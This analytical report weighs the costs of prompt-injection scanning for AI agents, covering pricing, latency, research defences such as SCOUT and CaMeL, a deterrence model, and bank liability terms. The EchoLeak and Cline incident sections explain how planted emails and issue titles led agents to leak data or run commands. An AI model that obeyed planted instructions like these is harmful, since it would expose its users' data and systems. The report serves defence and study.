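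MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers a product that sends messages between agents to Amazon's scanner. By default, the product checks every session and fails closed, blocking messages it can't scan. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Bedrock Guardrails Policy* advises operators to begin production by scanning 50% of sessions or fewer "to control costs" while they learn what normal traffic looks like. It also suggests they consider failing open, which lets unscanned messages through, so that an outage at Amazon doesn't stop all their agents. The fail-open setting also lets through messages over 25,000 bytes, which are too long for the scanner, even when the scanner is working.

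Sampling is a poor way to scan selectively, because it skips risky and safe sessions at the same rate. At Amazon's bundled price, scanning only half of the texts in the running example would save the deployer $350 in charges and false alarms per million texts. It would also allow $400 of harm, of which the deployer would pay $80. Scanning all the email but not the price list could save as much money and lose far less protection.

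### How delay adds up

agentgateway's *About guardrails* estimates that a call to an outside scanning service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. A chatbot user would hardly notice one such delay. An agent that waits for one scan at each of 20 steps loses between one and four seconds. Checking both the request and the reply doubles that, and adding a second scanning service doubles it again, to between four and 16 seconds, because agentgateway runs its checks in sequence. By comparison, a search for fixed phrases or patterns takes less than a millisecond.

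The cost of the delay depends on whether anyone is waiting. Suppose an employee whose time costs $36 an hour, or one cent a second, does nothing else while the agent works. The table applies that rate to the running example, using Google's price and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Delay per scan | Price and false alarms, per million texts | Waiting time | Total cost | Harm prevented, to everybody |
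|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $0 | $200 | $800 |
| 50 ms | $200 | $500 | $700 | $800 |
| 100 ms | $200 | $1,000 | $1,200 | $800 |
| 200 ms | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 | $800 |

With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the employee's waiting time costs ten times as much as the scan itself, and scanning is no longer worthwhile even for society. But the employee could do something else in the meantime, and nobody waits for a job that runs overnight. A deployer could therefore scan everything in overnight jobs and be more selective when a person is waiting.

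A deployer can cap the delay with a timeout, after which the software stops waiting for the scan. MuleSoft's default is five seconds, so a scanner that responded just within the limit at every step could add nearly 100 seconds to a 20-step job. A MuleSoft sample configuration for high availability and cost control shortens the timeout to three seconds, scans only half of all sessions and fails open, which means it lets text through unchecked if the scan doesn't finish. With fail-open, a shorter timeout lets more unchecked text through when the scanner is slow.

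Deployers can also save time by running the scan while the model works. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does this by default for checks on the user's input. If the model needs two seconds to respond and the scan takes 200 milliseconds, the scan adds no delay. But OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools before the check finds a problem. The wasted tokens matter little when the scan flags only one text in a thousand. A tool call can be more serious, since the agent may not be able to recall an email or reverse a payment. OpenAI recommends waiting for the check when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high.

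These input checks cover only the user's initial request. To check tool results, a deployer has to attach separate checks to each tool, and these tool checks don't work with some built-in tools, including those that operate a computer or run shell commands.

Deployers could get most of the time savings at less risk by letting the model read a text during the scan but holding its next tool call until the result arrives. The scan will usually finish before the model is ready to make that call, so the agent rarely has to wait. If the scan flags the text, the deployer loses only the tokens the model has used so far.

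## SCOUT and the cost of stronger defences

A commercial scan such as Model Armor takes a fraction of a second and costs a fraction of a cent. Researchers have built defences that stop more attacks, but most of these need much more computing. Of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 33 need computation beyond the agent's own. Eighteen of the 33 call another language model, which adds delay and, if the deployer rents that model, a charge. Four need only extra training of the agent's model, so most of their cost comes up front rather than with every text. Ten of the 41 also need a person to do part of the work, such as writing a security policy or approving a data transfer.

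Delay figures can also mislead when they are reported without the number of tasks completed, because a defence can reduce running time by stopping the agent from working. When Wang and colleagues tested Progent, which checks tool calls against a list of permissions, the agent took 21% less time than with no defence. It was faster because it gave up early, and it completed fewer than 30% of its tasks.

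### Two comparisons from 2026

In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared their defence with 13 others, mostly on AgentDojo, a public test in which agents handle simulated office work, Slack messages, travel bookings and banking. When the agent tries to use a tool, AttriGuard runs it a second time on a copy of what it has read, reworded to turn commands into neutral statements. AttriGuard allows the tool call only if the second run makes an equivalent one. The table gives results for an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same standard attack planted in every task.

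| Defence | Seconds per task | Input tokens per task | User's task completed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 11,924 | 33% | 33% |
| PIGuard (trained classifier) | 6.7 | 4,088 | 11% | 2% |
| PromptArmor (second model removes injections) | 21.1 | 6,441 | 50% | 1% |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 | 12,804 | 53% | 0% |
| IPIGuard (plans tool use in advance) | 102.9 | 43,862 | 60% | 5% |
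| CaMeL (plans in advance, stricter) | 165.5 | 126,572 | 42% | 0% |

PIGuard sped the agent up by cutting so much text that the agent finished only one task in nine. CaMeL and IPIGuard isolate the agent's planning from outside text. On Gemini, CaMeL took 14 times as long as the undefended agent, and IPIGuard took 9 times as long. On Meta's Llama 3.3, they took about 7 and 4 times as long.

The token counts cover only the agent itself and leave out helper models, so they understate the token use of PromptArmor and AttriGuard. The Gemini counts also understate AttriGuard's overhead in normal use, because the undefended agent wasted tokens carrying out the attacker's instructions. Preventing that waste offset most of the tokens added by AttriGuard's second run. On Llama, which followed the attacker's instructions less often, AttriGuard doubled the agent's input tokens. A deployer that sees one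 attack in a million texts has almost no such waste to prevent, so its input tokens should come closer to doubling.

CaMeL's extra 115,000 input tokens would cost about $0.32 per task at the price AWS charges for GPT-5.6 Terra, if none came from a cache. Scanning everything the undefended agent read would cost less than half a cent at Amazon's rate. If an attack that reaches the agent does $1,000 of harm on average, CaMeL's extra tokens are worth their price to society when more than about one task in 3,200 contains an attack. For a deployer that pays a fifth of the loss, they are worth it only when more than about one task in 630 does. Both thresholds leave out the delay, which probably matters more than the token bill if somebody is waiting, and any tasks that CaMeL prevents the agent from finishing.

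The second comparison comes from *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Its defence, also called ActGuard, predicts which tools the agent is likely to use next. If the agent picks a different tool, ActGuard looks for the passage that caused the change. It also traces the details of each tool call, such as a web address, back to the text they came from. A second model then decides whether the passage is an injection. If it is, ActGuard removes only that passage and the agent tries again. The comparison uses AgentDyn, which has 560 attack cases. Its tasks are longer than AgentDojo's, and some of the outside instructions in them are legitimate. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the costs below count tokens weighted by price.

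| Defence | Cost relative to no defence | Seconds per task | User's task completed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 54 | 35.4% | 51.1% |
| Tool Filter (restricts the tools) | 5% | 25 | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Sandwich (repeats the user's request) | 95% | 66 | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 106% | 74 | 35.2% | 48.2% |
| ActGuard | 126% | 106 | 47.5% | 2.1% |
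| DRIFT (plans, then checks each deviation) | 128% | 237 | 19.1% | 3.6% |
| ProtectAI (trained classifier) | 146% | 101 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 183% | 118 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | 200% | 212 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Apart from ActGuard, the five defences with the lowest attack success all left the agent completing less than a fifth of its tasks. CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Dividing the time by the share of tasks completed gives about two and a half minutes per completed task for the undefended agent, under four minutes with ActGuard, 21 with DRIFT and about an hour with PIGuard.

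By the same measure, ActGuard used slightly fewer tokens per completed task than no defence, because it let the agent finish tasks that an attack would have ruined. That advantage would mostly disappear in ordinary use. Without attacks, the agent completed 48% of its tasks with ActGuard and 47% without it. If token use stayed the same, each completed task would take about a fifth more tokens with ActGuard.

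### Why the two tables don't combine

PIGuard and CaMeL appear in both comparisons, but their results differ sharply. PIGuard cut the agent's time by 42% in the first and more than doubled it in the second. CaMeL let the agent finish 42% of its tasks under attack in the first and none in the second. Both sets of results could be right, because the agents ran on different models and faced different jobs, and planning in advance works badly when each step depends on what the last one found. He and colleagues also excluded cases in which the user tells the agent to follow whatever a file says. AgentDyn deliberately includes legitimate outside instructions, so a filter that removes them ruins the job.

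Each comparison also comes from the inventors of one of the defences, who chose the test and set up their rivals' software. A deployer can't conclude from ActGuard's 106 seconds and AttriGuard's 32 that AttriGuard is three times as fast, because even the undefended agents' times differ by a factor of nearly five between tables. Comparisons within each table are more reliable, and a test on the deployer's own jobs would be better still.

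### Making each check faster

In *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, the Microsoft researcher Narendra (2026) found a way to reduce the delay without giving up the check. Many deployers use a guard model, a language model trained to read a text and write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Writing takes longer than reading because the model writes one token at a time. Narendra stopped four guard models partway through reading and applied a simple classifier to their internal state.

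The full checks took 171 to 365 milliseconds each on one data-center processor, and the shortened ones took 49 to 87. Over 20 steps in sequence, the shortened checks reduce the total wait from 3.4–7.3 seconds to 1–1.7 seconds. Accuracy on indirect injections, averaged over attacks and harmless texts, rose from between 50% and 72% to about 91%, where guessing would score 50%. Narendra did not test the method against attackers who adapt to it. The method also requires access to the guard model's internals, so a deployer can't use it with a rented scan that only accepts text.

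### How SCOUT chooses a check

Deployers can also save money by reserving the expensive check for texts that need it. SCOUT, described in *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, May 2026), makes that choice separately for each text. It has seven cheap detectors, ranging from a list of suspicious phrases to small trained classifiers, and one expensive judge, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which reads the text and gives a verdict. The judge takes about a second and a half, while the phrase list takes less than a millisecond.

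Before SCOUT goes into use, its operator runs every detector on 400 labelled example texts and records each verdict and how long it took. When a new text arrives, SCOUT finds the ten examples most similar to it in structure, ignoring topic. Structure includes whether the text is an email or a web page and how an instruction might be hidden in it. A small language model, the predictor, reads the records for the five closest examples and predicts whether each detector will judge the new text correctly and how long it will take.

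SCOUT then runs the cheap detectors that it predicts will be right, all at once, and takes a weighted vote. Each detector's weight is 60% its accuracy on the ten similar examples and 40% its accuracy on all 400. If the winning side's share of the weighted vote reaches a threshold set by the operator, the verdict stands. If not, SCOUT escalates the text to the judge, unless it predicts that the judge will be wrong, in which case the verdict still stands. If SCOUT predicts that none of the cheap detectors will be right, it sends the text straight to the judge.

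Suppose three detectors vote, with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The first two classify the text as an attack and the third classifies it as harmless. The weighted share for "attack" is 1.7 out of 2.2, or 0.77. An operator with a threshold of 0.75 would block the text at once, while one with a threshold of 0.875 would pay for the judge.

The operator can also start from a time budget, because the predictor estimates how long each route will take. On the main test set its estimates of total time were off by 2.5% on average, but on other test sets it underestimated by up to 29%.

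### What SCOUT achieved

Zhang and colleagues built SCOUT-450, a test set of 255 attacks and 195 harmless texts, all invented. More than half of the attacks hide an instruction inside long, complicated text, such as a web page or a chain of emails. The table compares SCOUT at three thresholds with some competing methods.

| Set-up | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
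| Phrase list and similar rules | 65.1% | 26.7% | under 0.001 |
| DeBERTa (small trained classifier) | 23.1% | 32.8% | 0.02 |
| PIGuard | 9.8% | 63.6% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o judges every text | 11.8% | 2.1% | 1.46 |
| SCOUT, threshold 0.55 | 10.6% | 20.5% | 0.19 |
| SCOUT, threshold 0.75 | 7.5% | 12.8% | 0.49 |
| SCOUT, threshold 0.875 | 6.3% | 7.2% | 0.88 |

At the highest of these thresholds, SCOUT missed 16 attacks and took 40% less time than the judge alone, which missed 30. SCOUT can outperform its own judge because the cheap detectors catch some attacks that GPT-4o misses. Of 42 attacks that try to misuse the agent's tools, for example, the judge missed nine and SCOUT missed one.

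These differences are fairly small in absolute terms, and Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.875 using the results on SCOUT-450 itself, which probably makes SCOUT look better than it is. A simpler system with the same detectors and judge but no predictor missed about 23 attacks, so adding the predictor catches seven more. Zhang and colleagues also tested SCOUT with two judges on three outside test sets of 1,000 texts each, and it did reasonably well. It saved time in all six combinations and missed fewer attacks in five. In the sixth, it missed 13.8% of attacks, while GPT-4o alone missed 0.8%.

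SCOUT's weakness is false alarms. It flagged 14 harmless texts, while the judge flagged four. In the running example, where one text in a million carries an attack and a false alarm costs ten cents, SCOUT's false alarms would cost $7,200 per million texts and the judge's $2,100, while the attacks would do only $1,000 of harm. SCOUT flagged 11% of the plain harmless texts but only 4% of the harmless texts that contained instructions, so ordinary texts may not set off fewer alarms than this test set, which was built to be hard.

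On those figures, a deployer shouldn't use either SCOUT or the judge on ordinary web pages. In a mailbox that attackers have targeted, SCOUT's better detection outweighs its extra false alarms when more than about one text in 11,000 contains an attack. If an employee whose time costs a cent a second is waiting, SCOUT is slightly cheaper than the judge even before counting its better detection, because it saves $5,800 of the employee's time per million texts and its extra false alarms cost $5,100.

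With these numbers, a deployer would lose money by lowering the threshold from 0.875 to 0.55, even if it bore only a small share of the loss. The change saves 0.69 seconds per text, worth $6,900 per million texts at the same rate, but the extra false alarms cost $13,300. False alarms therefore give the deployer a reason to keep the higher threshold, which also protects everyone else. In the Model Armor example the incentive was the reverse, because a laxer setting produced fewer alarms.

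### The cost of a two-stage check

SCOUT is an elaborate version of a two-stage check, in which a cheap check looks at everything and passes doubtful texts to an expensive one. Let *c₁* be the cost of the cheap check, *c₂* the cost of the judge and *r* the escalation rate, the share of texts that go on to the judge. The expected cost per text is

*c₁ + r·c₂*.

This is less than the cost of judging everything as long as *r* is below 1 − *c₁/c₂*. The formula works for time as well as money. SCOUT escalated 57% of the texts in SCOUT-450, and a judgment took 1.46 seconds, so the judge accounts for 0.83 of the 0.88 seconds SCOUT took on average. The predictor and the cheap detectors account for the other 0.05, so making them faster would barely reduce the delay, whereas halving the escalation rate would nearly halve it.

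A first scan of a 4,000-character text costs $0.00032 at Amazon's price, and having the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the same text costs about $0.00275, not counting the verdict it writes. With SCOUT's escalation rate, the total is $0.0019 per text, nearly twice the $0.001 of harm that attacks would do without any scanning. With an escalation rate of 5%, the total is $0.00046. The judge adds $0.00014 of that and could prevent at most the $0.0002 of harm that the first scan misses, so a good judge might save slightly more than it costs. SCOUT-450 contains many hard cases, and a deployer's ordinary traffic may well produce fewer escalations, but only a trial on that traffic would show how many.

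A two-stage check can't correct its first stage's confident mistakes, because those texts never reach the judge. In SCOUT, these mistakes were mostly false alarms. The first-stage detectors caused 13 of the 14 false alarms but only 2 of the 16 missed attacks, as the other 14 had gone to the judge. A deployer that rarely meets attacks could therefore send each text the detectors flag as an attack to the judge before blocking it. This would remove many of the false alarms, but the judge would also let through some attacks that the detectors had caught.

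### Why random checks rarely deter

A deployer can save money more simply by scanning a random share of its texts, as MuleSoft suggests for the start of production. One argument for this is that attackers who can't tell which texts the deployer will scan might give up, which would make even the unscanned texts safer.

To test the argument, suppose that a deployer scans a fraction *q* of texts at random and that each scan catches an attack with probability *d*. An attempt costs the attacker *k*. If no scan stops it, it earns *G* on average, counting the attempts that the agent ignores. The attack gets through with probability 1 − *q·d*, so it pays as long as

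*(1 − q·d)·G > k*.

To make the attack unprofitable, the deployer must scan a share greater than

*q = (1 − k/G) / d*.

If *d* = 0.9, *G* = $100 and an attempt costs $20, the deployer has to scan more than 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of its texts, so random scanning saves little compared with scanning everything. If an attempt costs $1, the formula gives 110%, which is impossible. Even when the deployer scans every text, one attack in ten gets through and earns $100, so each $1 attempt brings in $10 on average.

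The cheaper case is probably more realistic, because an attacker who spends $20 writing an injection and sends it to 20 mailboxes has spent only $1 on each. Random checks work better for tax returns because a cheat who is caught pays a fine that can be much larger than the tax. The sender of a caught injection loses only *k* and is usually anonymous.

Detectors also do worse against attacks adapted to them, as He and colleagues found when they repeated part of their test with such attacks. If *d* fell to 0.7, a $20 attempt would still be profitable for the attacker even if the deployer scanned everything.

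In this model, scanning half the texts stops some attacks but deters none, because every attempt that was profitable on average remains so. Real attackers have different costs, so some would drop out earlier. Reducing the average gain, *G*, can deter attacks. If a limit on payments cuts *G* from $100 to $5, an attempt costing $1 becomes unprofitable on average once the deployer scans more than 89% of texts. At $100, even scanning every text would not be enough.

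### Choosing by possible harm

Instead of sampling at random, a deployer can scan the texts that could do the most damage. Suppose a deployer handles a million texts. An agent that can make payments reads 100,000 of them, and an attack on it does $5,500 of harm on average. An agent that only writes summaries reads the other 900,000, and an attack on it does $500 of harm. The average harm from an attack across all the texts is still $1,000, and scans still cost $420 per million texts and catch 80% of attacks.

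| What the deployer scans | Cost | Harm prevented, to everybody | Harm prevented, to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 100,000 texts | $42 | $80 | $16 |
| The 100,000 that the paying agent reads | $42 | $440 | $88 |
| The 900,000 that the summarizing agent reads | $378 | $360 | $72 |

For the same $42, choosing texts to scan by their potential harm prevents more than five times as much damage as choosing them at random. A deployer that pays a fifth of the loss would not scan a random sample, but it would scan everything the paying agent reads. It would leave the other texts unscanned, which is also best for society because scanning them costs more than it saves. So selective scanning can be right for everybody even when the deployer's share of the loss is small, provided that the harm is concentrated and the deployer knows where.

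This method is also harder for attackers to get around, because an attacker who targets the summarizing agent to avoid the scans reaches an agent that can do less. The deployer has to keep the two agents separate, though. If the paying agent later reads the summaries, they can carry an injection to it, so they need scanning too.

### Why past attacks mislead

Deployers may instead be tempted to scan only the channels where they have found attacks. Suppose the bookkeeping firm finds ten injections in its email one month and none in its support tickets, so it scans all its email and none of its tickets. With the figures used above and an attempt that costs $20, an attacker now loses $10 on average by email but earns $80 through a ticket. Attackers who notice the difference will switch to tickets.

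The firm's records then become misleading about both channels. They show few attacks in email, because the scans have driven attackers away, and none in tickets, because nobody is looking. A manager who trusted them might cut back on email scanning and keep ignoring tickets. The chance of an attack, *p* in the rule for when to scan, depends partly on what the firm scans, so the firm can't assume that last month's figure for each channel still holds.

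Detectors that learn from past attacks have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to label texts directly as attacks or harmless. It caught 98% of the attacks in SCOUT-450, which resemble its training examples, but only 25% to 47% of those in the three outside test sets. Most of the attacks it missed would never have appeared in a deployer's records, because a missed injection looks like harmless text until somebody notices the damage.

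Random sampling is more useful for finding out which channels attackers have moved to than for deterring them. The firm could scan everything that reaches its paying agent and a random sample of every other channel, but the sample has to be fairly large. If the firm receives 10,000 tickets a month, one in 1,000 carries an attack, and the scanner detects 90% of the attacks it scans, a 1% sample has about a 9% chance of catching at least one. A 10% sample has about a 59% chance. At Amazon's price, scanning 1,000 tickets of 4,000 characters each would cost 32 cents, and scanning all 10,000 would cost $3.20.

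## Two incidents and who paid: EchoLeak and the Cline package compromise

The $1,000 loss per attack in the running example is an assumption. Real losses are harder to find, but two cases are documented well enough to show who bore which costs. In the first, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, and Microsoft fixed it before any known attack. In the second, someone stole the credentials for publishing the coding tool Cline and used them to put unwanted software on its users' machines.

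### EchoLeak

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal a firm's data by sending an employee one email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions inside and place confidential details in the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then load the image, sending the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

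Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers that month. Both companies disclosed the flaw on June 11, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, said the time Microsoft took was on the "(very) high side" (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). He attributed this partly to the novelty of the problem, since Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain it to them.

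Nobody is known to have lost anything. Microsoft said it had dealt with the flaw before it affected customers, and in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none", meaning CISA knew of no attacks. Customers could hardly check for themselves, because the malicious email could also contain instructions for Copilot not to mention it. The assurance therefore rests mainly on what Microsoft could see.

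### Cline

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests ("issues") posted on the project's public GitHub page. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that any GitHub user could open an issue and that the agent reading it could run commands. The agent had few permissions on GitHub itself. But it shared a store of temporary files with the process that released Cline's nightly test versions, and that process held the credentials for publishing Cline.

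The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. He recounts in *Clinejection* that he reported it on January 1 and tried three more times over the next five weeks without getting a useful reply. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour.

By then someone else had already attacked. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced an injection to an issue that an unknown account opened on January 28. The account had copied the wording from a public duplicate of the project where Khan had been running tests.

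Cline replaced its credentials after Khan's post but deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. On February 10, Khan passed on an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still worked. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the npm credential Cline had failed to delete to publish version 2.3.0 of the tool, which also installed the AI agent OpenClaw without asking. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

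The link between the January issue and the February release is an inference, though a strong one. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly release process from January 31 to February 3, but could not be certain that the attacker got in through the agent. Bargury says he has high confidence in his account.

Users downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline says the release contained no malicious code. Likhith, whose employer sells protection against such attacks, still considers the release dangerous because OpenClaw can run commands and read files across the machine. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Endor Labs, another security company, judged the overall impact low.

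### Who could have prevented the harm, and who paid

| | EchoLeak | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Best placed to prevent it | Microsoft | Cline |
| Cost of prevention | Unknown; some loss of usefulness | A less capable agent and slightly slower releases |
| Paid for the repair | Microsoft | Cline, and users who cleaned up their machines |
| Exposed | Firms using Copilot, and anyone whose data they held | People and firms that installed version 2.3.0 |
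| Compensated | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody, as far as is known |

The researchers' own accounts disagree on whether Copilot's customers could have protected themselves. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. In the question-and-answer page of *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs blames Copilot's default configuration and mentions that firms could tell Copilot to ignore external email. If that setting worked, it was free to switch on, but it would have made Copilot less useful. A bookkeeping firm's assistant, for example, couldn't have read any email from the firm's clients.

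Microsoft paid for the whole repair, since customers had nothing to install, but it might not have paid for losses from stolen data. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and for months some of them faced a risk that Microsoft knew about and they did not. The silence was defensible because telling customers sooner would also have alerted attackers, but customers that might have turned off external email didn't know they had a reason to.

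Cline could have prevented the compromise cheaply. Khan advised removing the agent's ability to run commands and edit files, keeping shared temporary files out of the release process, and publishing test versions under separate credentials. He estimates that giving up the shared files would add a few minutes to each build. Khan could also have kept his test copy private at no loss to himself, although an attacker might have found the weakness without it.

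A faster reaction on February 17 would also have helped. Likhith's company flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* cites about 90,000 downloads of Cline's tool in a normal week, or roughly 540 an hour. If Cline had withdrawn the release within an hour, it would have prevented about seven-eighths of the downloads.

Cline's staff removed the agent, audited past releases and published the clean version. Users had to do the rest. According to the advisory reproduced by OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, they should update, check the version number, look for OpenClaw and uninstall it if they don't want it. If each download led to half an hour of work at $36 an hour, the wage in the earlier example about delay, the users' time was worth $72,000 in total. This estimate could be far too high, because automated systems make many downloads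 and some users surely did nothing. But half an hour could be too low for a company that had to search hundreds of machines and replace its passwords. Product liability law might give some users a claim, but a lawsuit is rarely worthwhile over half an hour of a developer's time.

### Three kinds of failure

An injection can succeed because nobody scanned the text or because a scan missed it. A separate failure is giving an agent such wide permissions that a single miss can do serious harm. Buying more scans helps only when text would otherwise go unscanned.

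Microsoft did scan the EchoLeak email, but its classifier missed the attack because the email read like a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Ravia adds that training such classifiers requires many real examples, which are scarce. Running the same classifier again would not have helped, and one strict enough to catch this email would probably have flagged many ordinary business requests.

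Copilot's wide access made the miss more serious. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison counts EchoLeak as an example of the "lethal trifecta", a phrase he uses for a system that combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. After the miss, the attack still had to get past a filter on outside links and a restriction on where images could come from, and it got past both. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside email apart from internal documents in what the model reads, and accept that Copilot might then ignore some relevant information.

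The Cline settings that Khan published show no scan. The title of each issue went straight into the agent's instructions, and in Khan's tests on a copy of the project, the agent obeyed the planted text every time. A scan might still have missed that text, because coding agents are routinely asked to install packages. The agent's permissions were the more serious failure. If it had only been able to read files and reply to issues, the same title could still have fooled it, but the attacker could not have used it to run code.

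Neither scanning nor permissions explains everything that went wrong at Cline. If the maintainers had acted on Khan's first report, the attacker would have found no agent to target on January 28. Even after the theft, deleting the right credential on February 9 would have prevented the bad release. (Cline did check, but the npm page it used showed no active credentials when one was still working.)

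### Whether cost explains the missing check

Nothing published about either case shows that a deployer skipped a scan to save money. Microsoft was already paying for a classifier and several other safeguards. Gruss, who had reason to be critical, told Goldman that Microsoft "tried to block it in multiple paths across the chain".

Scanning every issue its agent read would have cost Cline no more than about $3 at Amazon's price, assuming 4,000 characters per issue. GitHub numbers a project's issues and proposed code changes in a single sequence, and the change that removed the agent was number 9,211. So the agent can't have read many more than 9,200 issues, even if it went through the project's entire history.

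The rule for when to scan leads to the same conclusion. One attack in 9,200 texts is about 110 in a million, compared with one in a million in the running example. If Cline paid a fifth of a $72,000 loss and the scan caught 80% of attacks, scanning would have been worth about $1.25 per issue to Cline. It would have cost $0.00042 per issue, including false alarms. Cline would have gained from scanning even if it had paid only 1% of the loss.

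This calculation relies on hindsight because it uses the attack rate of a project that was attacked, as though Cline could have known that rate in advance. Many other projects run similar agents, and counting those that nobody attacked would lower the rate. But the gap is about 3,000-fold, so the rate would have to fall very far before bearing only a small share of the loss could explain why Cline didn't scan.

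A shortage of staff time is a likelier explanation. According to Khan, the agent was meant to relieve maintainers of the first response to issues, and the reports that could have prevented the compromise went unanswered for more than five weeks. Cline later told him that its response time had been "unacceptable". Maintainers who are short of time may never compare scanning prices. Staff time costs money too, but cheaper scans would do little about the shortage, whereas safer default settings might help.

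### Why loss data are scarce

The AI Incident Database lists Cline, users of its command-line tool, and software developers as harmed, but gives no figure for their losses. Such figures are normally missing. Privacy laws in many countries require firms to report leaks of personal data, but no general rule requires a deployer to publish what an injection cost it or its users.

Rules for reporting flaws don't fill the gap. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges that, until recently, cloud companies didn't disclose flaws they had fixed unless customers had to act. In that post, Microsoft promised to publish an entry for every critical flaw in its cloud services. The catalogue's own rules say only that companies "SHOULD" disclose flaws that could do significant harm. When Microsoft published an entry for another Copilot flaw of this type in 2026, it said that it had already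 fixed the flaw, that users didn't need to do anything and that the entry was for transparency. An outsider can learn from such an entry that a loss was possible, but not whether one occurred.

Severity scores don't measure losses. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, but no losses have been documented. In November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft fixed the flaw, GCVE's record listed an estimated 7% chance that attackers would exploit it within 30 days.

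Attribution is difficult even when an attack leaves traces. The attacker's account and the January issue have disappeared from GitHub. Bargury recovered the issue from a public archive of GitHub activity, but he did not recover the attacker's program. He still doesn't know who was behind the account, though he suspects a bug hunter giving a demonstration. An injection in a private mailbox would leave no public record, so open-source projects are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

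All of this makes the chance of an attack, *p*, and the average loss, *L*, hard to estimate, and the estimates depend on which attacks are missing from the records. Suppose ten million texts carry ten attacks, of which nine do $100 of harm each and one does $9,100. This gives the running example's figures of one attack in a million texts and an average loss of $1,000, so the expected loss is $0.001 per text.

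If only the largest attack is reported, the records show a tenth as many attacks, with an average loss of $9,100. The low count and the high average nearly cancel out, so the estimated expected loss is $0.00091. If four of the small attacks are reported but the largest is not, the estimate falls to $0.00004, a twenty-fifth of the true figure. A scan that costs $0.00042 and stops 80% of attacks would then look like a waste of money, although it is worth buying for society.

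The second error is more worrying for deployers and for insurers setting premiums. A bad release on a public registry gets noticed within minutes, but the victim of an EchoLeak-style theft might never find out about it, and the theft could cost much more.

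## Bank terms that make customers liable for their AI agents

Losses from prompt injection are hard to count, but a contract can specify in advance who pays for them. In autumn 2026, several large US banks wrote such rules for outside agents, which are AI agents that customers get from other companies and use on their bank accounts. The banks first moved to stop these agents from transferring money, then made customers responsible for whatever the agents do. Citi holds customers responsible even after a thief has obtained their password from the agent.

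### Keeping outside agents away from the money

Meta launched Muse, a consumer AI assistant, in September 2026. On October 13, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon announced that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). He argued that giving these agents unrestricted access would expose the bank and its customers to unacceptable risks.

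Other institutions took similar positions within a week. Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can still give some data services read-only access, as Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports. Bank of America limited agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. The broker Charles Schwab was turning Muse away dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, gave unclear liability as the reason, since neither the institution nor the customer controls an outside agent. (His remarks appear in a Chinese report, 金融界's *划清界限* (2026).)

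The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that assistants could sweep idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings. JPMorgan is building its own cash sweep. The security worry may be sincere, but a bank with that much to lose would probably want to block agents even if they were safe.

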